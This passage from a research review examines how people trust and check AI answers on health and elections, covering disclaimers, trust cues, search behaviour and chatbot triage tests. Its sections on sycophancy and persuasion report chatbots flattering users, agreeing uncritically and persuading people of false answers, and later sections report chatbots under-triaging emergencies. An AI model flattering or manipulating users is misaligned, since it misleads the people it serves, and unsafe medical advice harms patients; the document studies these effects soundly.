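| Doctors' | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. Ratings of the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers didn't differ significantly, and people were similarly willing to follow the advice in all three.

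The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence than it appears for the researchers' conclusion that people put dangerous trust in inaccurate AI advice. The doctors' answers were brief forum replies, some with spelling mistakes, and people found them harder to understand. The physicians who graded the AI answers also knew an AI had written them. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of each answer, rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally accurate. Some AI answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been more accurate than their grade indicated.

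More worryingly, high-accuracy AI answers scored only 0.20 points higher for trustworthiness than low-accuracy ones, a small gap given that individual ratings typically varied by about a full point. The two groups of answers were similar in length, tone and readability. Readers can't use a fluent, doctor-like style to tell good advice from bad if it is equally common in both.

### Warnings

Chatbots used to warn people more often that they were not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted how many answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. GPT-3.5, the only 2022 model, included one in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023,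 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for early 2025.

Warnings did decline, but unevenly across models. A 2024 version of Gemini gave warnings in 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the rate of GPT-3.5, so the averages depend partly on which companies' models the study included. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may have remained common. They also tested the models through the interface for software developers, and the public apps can add their own notices. ChatGPT, for instance, has displayed the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", which *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* used as a test warning.

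A notice that appears under every answer doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad. Warnings written by the model could, but they don't seem to be more common where the danger is greater. Across all the models Sharma and colleagues tested, warnings appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, 4.8% of those about emergencies, and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, such as taking ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a warning and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

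Evidence that warnings change behaviour is also limited. In *But it sounded confident*, the effect of disclaimers on people's willingness to get a second opinion varied across sets of symptoms.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested disclaimers in different positions with 52 people and found no significant difference in how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. However, the study is small, and its main measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 among people who saw one.

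### Friendliness, flattery and persuasion

A friendly tone can make people less careful. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, the study of community health workers in India, workers followed the chatbot's wrong answers only 9.1% of the time when it spoke as the health department. When it spoke as a friend and fellow worker, they accepted its right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. On familiar subjects such as vaccination schedules, they took the friendly tone as a colleague's agreement and moved on. The official tone interrupted their routine and made them think.

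These workers knew enough to catch the errors once they slowed down. A patient who knows nothing about vaccination schedules might believe the health department, so an official tone could make overreliance worse among the general public.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a voter writes, "I've missed the registration deadline, haven't I?" A chatbot that always agrees will be right only when the voter is, so its agreement gives her no new information, though she may still find it reassuring.

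Experiments disagree about whether sycophancy raises trust, but in the two described here, people trusted the more sycophantic chatbot more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model had more confidence in its abilities and integrity, and were keener to use it again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a standard chatbot, which was already fairly sycophantic, with one designed to be objective. Trust averaged 4.26 out of 5 for the standard version and 3.73 for the objective one.

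Obvious flattery can lower trust, though. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot less when they considered it obsequious and more when they considered it enthusiastic. Trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically the chatbot seemed to agree with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination fake or manipulative. Agreement may raise trust most when people don't notice it as flattery.

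*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes opposite reactions among beginners who worked on problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. One participant said the constant agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt" and would have preferred a rude chatbot. Another brought a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic version, which correctly contradicted it. The participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable because the correction was unwelcome.

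In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion over several conversations. In four experiments, people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds, but it may not have been the cause, because the researchers did not assign it at random.

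The third experiment tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. In the last conversation, the assistant argued against an answer that the person had confidently got right. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% gave in if the assistant had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health likewise rarely find out whether a particular answer was right.

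Conversation helped people somewhat to tell true claims from false ones, because it raised acceptance of true answers much more than of false ones. In the earlier rounds without feedback, people who had disagreed with the assistant accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones after discussing them. When the assistant gave only a one-line answer with no discussion, they accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones.

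In the fourth experiment, the AI's advantage when it argued for the truth was smaller and not quite significant. It persuaded people 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones. Human advisers did so 65% and 33% of the time, respectively, so people resisted false arguments better when they came from a human.

### Cues that separate right from wrong

The table shows, in percentage points, how adding a cue changed the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted. The most useful cues widen the gap between the two shares.

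| Cue added | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| First-person doubt | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | −3.0 | −8.4 |
| Impersonal doubt | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | −11.7 | −15.2 |
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Shading on uncertain words | Villavicencio and colleagues | +5.9 | +5.6 |
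| One uncertainty score | Villavicencio and colleagues | −6.1 | +3.4 |

Real, relevant sources seem the most useful, since they improved both figures. First-person doubt comes next, because it made people miss few right answers. Contradictions also seem useful, though the evidence is thinner. So does wording that matches the model's internal confidence, although it improved people's estimates but not their decisions. An official tone helped health workers who already knew the subject.

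Doubt phrased impersonally mostly lowered trust in all answers, right or wrong, and shaded words mostly raised it. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The single score lowered acceptance of right answers and raised acceptance of wrong ones, though both changes are small enough to be chance. Longer answers made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A doctor-like style, standard warnings and flattery probably also affect trust in right and wrong answers alike, since none of them has much connection with whether an answer is right.

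Citing sources and expressing doubt seem to help largely by getting people to look beyond the answer, so they can help only as much as people are willing to check.

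## How often people check an answer before acting on it

About two-thirds of people who see AI summaries on health searches say they usually open links afterward, but browsing records show clicks after far fewer searches. People also say they check search engine results more often than chatbot answers. The records give little support for that difference, because people who see only a list of links seldom open more than one page.

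### Following up with a professional

In KFF's poll of February and March 2026, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional.

Some people who follow up with a doctor were going to see one anyway, so the visit isn't always a check on the AI's answer. 28% of AI health users said a major reason for using AI was that their test results arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. More than half of the people who used AI for physical health asked it for help deciding whether to seek care, and for some of them, staying at home without following up was the right decision.

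Young adults who use AI for physical health are less likely than users of all ages to see a professional afterwards. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so only about 42% of the young users saw a professional. For mental health, about 43% of young users did, almost the same as for users of all ages.

People acted on unconfirmed information from the internet long before chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite a 2013 survey in which 35% of US respondents had used the internet to diagnose a condition. Of those, 35% had not confirmed the diagnosis with a clinician. The share of AI users who didn't follow up in KFF's poll was somewhat higher, at 42%, but KFF asked about any physical health advice, much of it presumably less serious than a diagnosis.

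The West Health-Gallup poll of late 2025 came closer to measuring reliance. It found that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days had skipped a provider visit they would otherwise have made. About a quarter of adults were recent users, so this is between 3% and 4% of all adults. The poll figure doesn't show how many of them needed the visit.

### Cross-checking health information

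Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 English-speaking adults from several countries in May 2024. For each kind of online source people had used for health in the past year, the survey asked whether they had cross-checked the information and whether they had followed it.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
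| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Yun and Bickmore describe chatbot users as more cautious than search engine users. Chatbot users did follow advice less often, but they also checked it less often, which doesn't fit that description. Thirty people followed a chatbot's advice and 12 cross-checked, so at least 18 people, or 29% of chatbot users, followed advice without reporting any check. At least 40 search engine users, or 14%, did the same.

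People rated all the sources about equally trustworthy, so trust doesn't explain the gap in checking. The subjects they asked about may explain some of it. Half of search users had looked up medication, compared with 27% of chatbot users, and people have more reason to check an answer about medication than one about exercise.

The comparison also favours search engines because it counts people instead of answers. Nearly everyone used a search engine, probably many times that year, and may have answered "yes" after checking only once. Someone who asked a chatbot one question had only one chance to check. The chatbot figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 31%, though the top of that range is still well below the 49.5% for search engines.

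Of the 16 checking methods that chatbot users described, six were Google searches and six were established medical websites. None involved a health professional, although consulting one was the most common way to check search results (40 of 132 people). This may still be consistent with KFF's 58%, because a patient can see a doctor about a symptom without mentioning the chatbot's answer.

Only five of 214 people said they had used AI to check information from search engines or health websites. That has probably changed since 2024. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, notes that people now report using chatbots to check whether something they have read is true.

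### Checking election information

In summer 2026, AP-NORC asked adults where they go first to find out whether news about the midterm elections is true. An internet search was the most common answer, at 37%, while 8% named national television networks, 6% social media, 4% chatbots and 3% federal agencies. In the same survey, 49% said verification by scientists would make them very likely to consider information factual, and 9% said this about verification by an AI bot or agent.

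People who prefer search may still end up using an AI summary to check. The question was also about news, so the responses don't show how many voters confirm a registration deadline that a chatbot gave them.

Practical voting information should be easier to check, because election offices publish it. In the same poll, 63% of adults said it was easy to find factual information about how to register, and 54% said the same about how to cast a ballot. Only 30% found it easy to know whether election information was true. All three figures had fallen since 2024, when they were 71%, 63% and 38%.

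### What people say and what they click

In April 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people who had seen AI answers to health searches how often they went on to follow links to websites or other resources. Of these people, 31% said always, 34% said often, and only 8% said rarely or never.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who let an app record which pages they visited in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link in the summary on 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked a result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% without one.

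If "often" means half the time and everyone who gave Annenberg a lower answer never clicks, people would follow links after about 48% of AI health answers, roughly five times the rate Pew Research Center recorded. Some of the gap comes from what Pew measured. Its figures cover searches on every subject, and people may well click more when they search about their health. Pew also counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. But people probably overstate their checking too, since most know they ought to do it.

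In August 2026, Pew reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the gap in clicks remained after accounting for the wording of each search and each person's habits. The gap narrowed as searches got longer, so it may be smaller for a full question about ibuprofen than for a two-word search. Because the data were observational, Pew couldn't determine whether the summaries caused the difference.

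In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide Google's AI Overviews from 374 randomly chosen people, while another 396 used Google as normal. When Google produced a summary, people who saw it clicked an average of 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72% with the summary and 54% without it. When Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference.

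The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page. When the summary was lower down, people clicked about 0.68 links per search whether or not the extension hid it. But Google decides where each summary goes, so the searches with summaries at the top may also involve different kinds of question from those with summaries lower down.

Agarwal and Sen later found that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of clicks. People who visited a website stayed about as long whether or not they had seen a summary, so summaries don't seem to replace many quick visits with a few careful ones.

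### What it costs to check a finished answer

Checking an answer takes less effort with a search engine than with a chatbot, because the results page already lists other sources. A voter who opens a blog post about the registration deadline can go back and click on the state's website. If a chatbot tells her the deadline, she has to suspect that it might be wrong, choose another source, search for it and find the date on the page. She is also less likely to suspect an error, because she doesn't see where sources disagree. If the date turns out to be correct, checking hasn't changed what she does, so she has little reason to do it next time.

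Citations make an answer easier to check by putting a source one click away, but long answers with many sources take more work. Checking every claim would use up most of the time the summary had saved.

Summaries may reduce visits to sources even when those visits would take people very little effort. When Agarwal and Sen removed the summaries for some people, those people opened more pages but thought information was just as easy to find and rated the results just as highly. Over 95% of them either noticed no change or weren't sure.

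### Asking the same chatbot again

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" or repeat the question in a new conversation. This tests whether the chatbot is consistent, but the second answer comes from the same model and often from the same web pages, so it is likely to repeat any mistake in the first.

Asking a chatbot the same question twice can be a weak check, as a hypothetical example shows. A chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Asked again, it repeats 882 of its right answers and 80 of its 100 wrong ones. A user who accepts an answer only when the chatbot gives it twice still accepts 80 wrong answers out of 962, an error rate of 8.3%, only slightly better than the original 10%.

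Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 yes-or-no questions, checks each answer against a separate source, and accepts only the answers on which the two agree. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so only 1.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The second source helps, even though it is no more accurate than the chatbot, because it makes different mistakes.

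Repetition can make a false answer more convincing. *Althea* cites research in which people judged statements to be more accurate after seeing them repeatedly, whether or not they were true. If a chatbot changes its answer when a user questions it, that isn't good evidence that the first answer was wrong, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

Two AI tools may also make the same mistake if both drew on the same web page. Opening a page that the answer cites is a better check, but it only shows whether the answer matches the page, not whether the page is right. Checking a registration deadline with the state's election office shows whether both the answer and the cited page are right.

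### Relying on the top result

Search users also take shortcuts. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports an eye-tracking study of college students choosing from Google results. Some students saw the results in their original order, some saw the first two swapped, and some saw all ten reversed. Students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the extracts were less relevant to the task. Those who got worse results looked at them more carefully but still succeeded less often.

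A later replication by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, had more favourable results. It tested 25 German students in 2016. With the results in their normal order, about 80% of first clicks went to the top link. With the order reversed, about half went to the same link at the bottom of the page, and students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the results page instead of 16.5. Position influenced where they looked more than relevance did, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. But most were studying library and information management or a related subject, so they were probably better at searching than the general public.

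People may choose high-ranked links to save effort or, as *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) suggests, because they take a high rank as a sign of expertise. Glick and colleagues found evidence for both in a study of click rates, but concluded that rank matters mainly because the search engine's reputation carries over to the websites it lists. The same may happen with an AI summary at the top of the page.

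This makes it harder to argue that search users check more. Without a summary, people often have to open a page just to get an answer, so cross-checking takes a second click. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people without summaries clicked at least one link on 46% of searches and averaged 0.61 clicks per search. Subtracting the first clicks leaves 0.15 per search, so they opened a second page on at most 15% of searches.

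People who saw a summary clicked at least one link on 28% of searches, and many of those who clicked had probably read the summary too. By this count, people who saw a summary may have compared two texts more often than people who had only links. But some surely ignored the summary, and others may have opened a page it drew on. The count also excludes people who compared extracts without clicking or ran a second search.

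The experiment provides only limited evidence about chatbots. The extension sent a third group to Google's AI Mode for every search, and those who kept using it clicked on substantially fewer outside links than people using ordinary Google. But many people uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, so those who stayed were not typical. Search users report more checking and visit more websites than chatbot users, but the evidence that they compare sources more often is weak.

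### When searching makes false news more convincing

People can be misled even when they do check. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, in which US adults judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The table shows how asking people to search online changed the share who rated each kind of article as true, in percentage points.

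| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, but only Covid articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

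Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to "false or misleading".

Searching also tended to raise belief in true articles. This increase was larger than the one for false articles when separate groups judged the articles with and without searching, but smaller when the same people judged them before and after searching. Overall, searching made people more willing to believe what they read but did not reliably help them tell true articles from false ones.

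The fifth experiment suggests that unreliable search results may be the reason. Among people who searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in Google's results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to reliable or unreliable results, so the unreliable sites may not have caused the increase. Even people who saw only very reliable sites were no less likely to believe the false articles than people who hadn't searched.

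The wording of the search strongly affected the results. When people copied a false article's headline or web address into Google, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Someone who pastes a chatbot's mistaken claim into a search box could have the same problem, because the search engine looks for pages that match the claim.

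Aslett and colleagues chose popular news stories, some from low-quality sources, and reliable websites may have published little about them. Searches should work better for a registration deadline or a common drug interaction, since official or medical pages cover these directly. Results also differ for other kinds of misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, and the average score fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already had doubts before searching, which may have led them to look for evidence against the videos.

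AI can help people check news, but the benefit may not last. *Althea* describes an experiment by Rani and colleagues in which people judged news more accurately right after discussing it with a persuasive AI system. Four weeks later, they had become worse at detecting false news without its help.

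## Health: accuracy of the answers and the decisions people reach

In 2026 tests, leading chatbots gave acceptable answers to most health questions that included the relevant details, but they sometimes told people with emergencies to wait. Good answers also don't guarantee good decisions. In a randomised trial with older models, people who used a chatbot made no better decisions about what to do than people who mostly searched the web. The chatbot users often left out important symptoms and often passed over correct suggestions in the replies.

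### Accuracy on complete questions

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about lung and breathing problems. They used the chatbots' public websites in July 2026. A third of the questions were low risk, a third were moderate risk, and a third described emergencies. Respiratory physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, judged whether it was accurate and safe, mentioned the important warning signs, and recommended the right urgency of care. Deciding how urgently a patient needs care is called triage, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

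| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Clinically consistent when asked twice | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency for seven of the 150 questions, and four of those seven were emergencies. Xiao and colleagues chose an equal number of questions at each level of risk, so these figures don't measure how often the chatbots are right in everyday use. If most real questions are low risk, everyday accuracy is probably higher.

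That makes it hard for users to learn when to be careful. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 breathing questions describe an emergency. At the rate in the table, ChatGPT-5.5 would under-triage one or two of those 20. Someone who has asked it dozens of ordinary questions may never have seen it make such a mistake, so her good experience is little evidence of how it would handle an asthma attack.

Asking the question again would not reliably expose the errors. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round. When asked the same questions ten days later, it gave clinically different answers to only nine, so at least half of the unacceptable answers were clinically unchanged.

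The test was also easier than real life in one respect. Xiao and colleagues removed questions too incomplete to support a clinical judgement, but worried patients may well send such questions.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published an independent test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests, and made 16 versions of each of these 60 cases, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours,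 or going to the emergency department immediately.

In cases with a single correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health was most accurate at the two middle levels. It was right 93.0% of the time when the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of the time when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right only 35.2% of the time for people who could stay at home, because it usually recommended a doctor's visit they didn't need. For emergencies, it was right 48.4% of the time and otherwise recommended care within 24 to 48 hours.

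Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health failed to send people to the emergency room in 52% of emergency cases. This figure covers 33 of 64 responses, but all 64 concerned two illnesses: a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Adding those to the original 64 would cut the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, since both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

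The kinds of errors are more informative than the error rate. ChatGPT Health recognised well-known emergencies but underestimated conditions that were likely to get worse. In one asthma case, it identified mildly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as a good sign. A doctor could spot the problem in that explanation, but it would probably reassure a patient.

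Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that, in borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family made the recommended urgency more likely to change, from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%. But 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

ChatGPT Health's handling of suicidal thoughts was more worrying. It can show a banner that links to a crisis line. For a patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. The test results had no bearing on the danger, and users can't learn when to depend on the banner if irrelevant details like these affect whether it appears.

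### How the test format affects the results

Researchers in Sydney argue that the 52% figure depends heavily on how the test worked (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). ChatGPT Health had to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions, which are rules patients don't normally set.

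Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of each of the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original format, 81.8% of the answers were within the acceptable range, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions. For the four emergency cases, they compared three formats:

| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original message, answer as a letter | 17% |
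| Message reworded as a patient might write it, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Reworded message, answer in the model's own words | 50% |

The ordinary conversational format therefore did worst. But every free-text answer marked as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the marking scheme treated as equivalent to waiting 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report, and a single-message test can't show what would have happened next.

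Having to pick from lettered options can also make chatbots less accurate. In an asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 went from four of 25 to all 25, while two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

These results are good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't show that the advice is safe. A person having a severe asthma attack who reads "get seen today" may wait until the afternoon, and advice that depends on a further check works only if the patient does the check correctly. The right standard is also uncertain. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers considered 20 safe, and in the hardest cases often disagreed with the urgency level the original researchers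 had set.

OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that it works as a triage tool in practice because people use it to decide whether to get help. They don't want people to stop using it, but Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a statement from the hospital system where they work, advises people with worsening or worrying symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot alone.

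### Wrong advice in Google's AI Overviews

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that some of Google's AI summaries gave false and potentially harmful advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), this is the opposite of standard advice, and specialists said it could increase patients' risk of dying. Another summary wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders contained "very dangerous advice".

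Google replied that the vast majority of its summaries were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It also said the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets. Search Engine Journal adds that Google defended the summaries by saying they link to reputable sources.

About a week later, Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reported that Google had removed some of them, including liver blood test summaries that experts had called dangerous. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026), Google wouldn't discuss individual removals and said it concentrates on broad improvements.

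The Guardian's examples show that serious errors reached the public, but not how common those errors were. Google's reply doesn't settle this either, because "the vast majority" could mean 90% or 99.9%. Its point about links would be stronger if people clicked them more often.

The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, found that the same search produced a different AI summary each time, drawn from different sources. Someone who looks up a symptom twice may therefore get different advice, and a researcher who tries to confirm an error may no longer find it.

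### Is ordinary search more accurate?

Few studies grade chatbot answers and search results by the same standard. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (August 2025) does so for answers from ChatGPT-4o and Google Web Search to questions about drugs for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Two physicians gave ChatGPT-4o an average of 5.83 for accuracy and 2.88 for completeness, compared with 4.75 and 1.68 for Google. One table in the article swaps the two accuracy scores, but the text and the reported difference both favour ChatGPT.

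The result suggests that a chatbot can give a more complete and accurate answer than search on a specialised subject. Google's answers were more concise, which may have lowered their scores for completeness. Both sets of answers were hard to read, at roughly a college graduate's reading level.

A search user can open several pages, ignore a poor one and try different search terms, so grading the answers a search returns doesn't measure what the user ends up believing. To compare chatbots and search engines fairly, researchers have to let people use them and then grade the conclusions those people reach.

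### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK from August to October 2024. They released a preprint in 2025 and published the final paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, and revised them until they agreed on the best next step in each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions each scenario could indicate. Participants read up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, then chose a next step and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

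Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which can search the web before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no member of the public involved:

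| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversations with participants | Chose the right next step, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models alone. Bean and colleagues report that people in the chatbot groups named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the next step. Across all four groups, people chose the right step 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

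The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups combined, so its success rate was at most about 48%.

The research group claims on its website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. This is fair for identifying the condition but too strong for choosing the next step, the decision that matters most, where the chatbots made no measurable difference. Even the result for identifying the condition comes from a comparison with the search engines of 2024, when few British searches showed AI summaries, and with a public that had a well-known national health website to turn to.

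Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming relevant conditions. The other two models had no significant effect on this willingness. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the difference probably came from using GPT-4o, so people can think better of a chatbot after using it even when it hasn't helped them.

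### One headache, two conversations

One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly develops a very severe headache on a Friday night at the cinema. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and needs emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, includes two participants' exchanges with GPT-4o about this scenario.

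The first participant told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, that their neck was too stiff for them to look down, and that light hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers. It advised seeing a health professional only if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

The second participant reported the same stiff neck and sensitivity to light, added that the headache had come on suddenly and was their worst ever, and asked what to do. GPT-4o's reply was to seek emergency care at once because the symptoms could indicate meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

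The first participant had read that the headache was sudden but didn't pass this on, perhaps because "terrible" seemed to cover it. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o didn't ask, or indicate that the answer might change its advice. The missing word wasn't the only problem, because the first participant had mentioned neck stiffness and light sensitivity, both of which GPT-4o treated as part of the warning in the second conversation.

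Similarly, in a gallstones case, a participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. It is normal for a patient's first message to be incomplete, although The Star attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. Some users also asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation.

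The models made mistakes of their own. Two gave correct suggestions at first and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. One gave part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended Australia's emergency number to a participant in Britain.

### Correct suggestions that people didn't use

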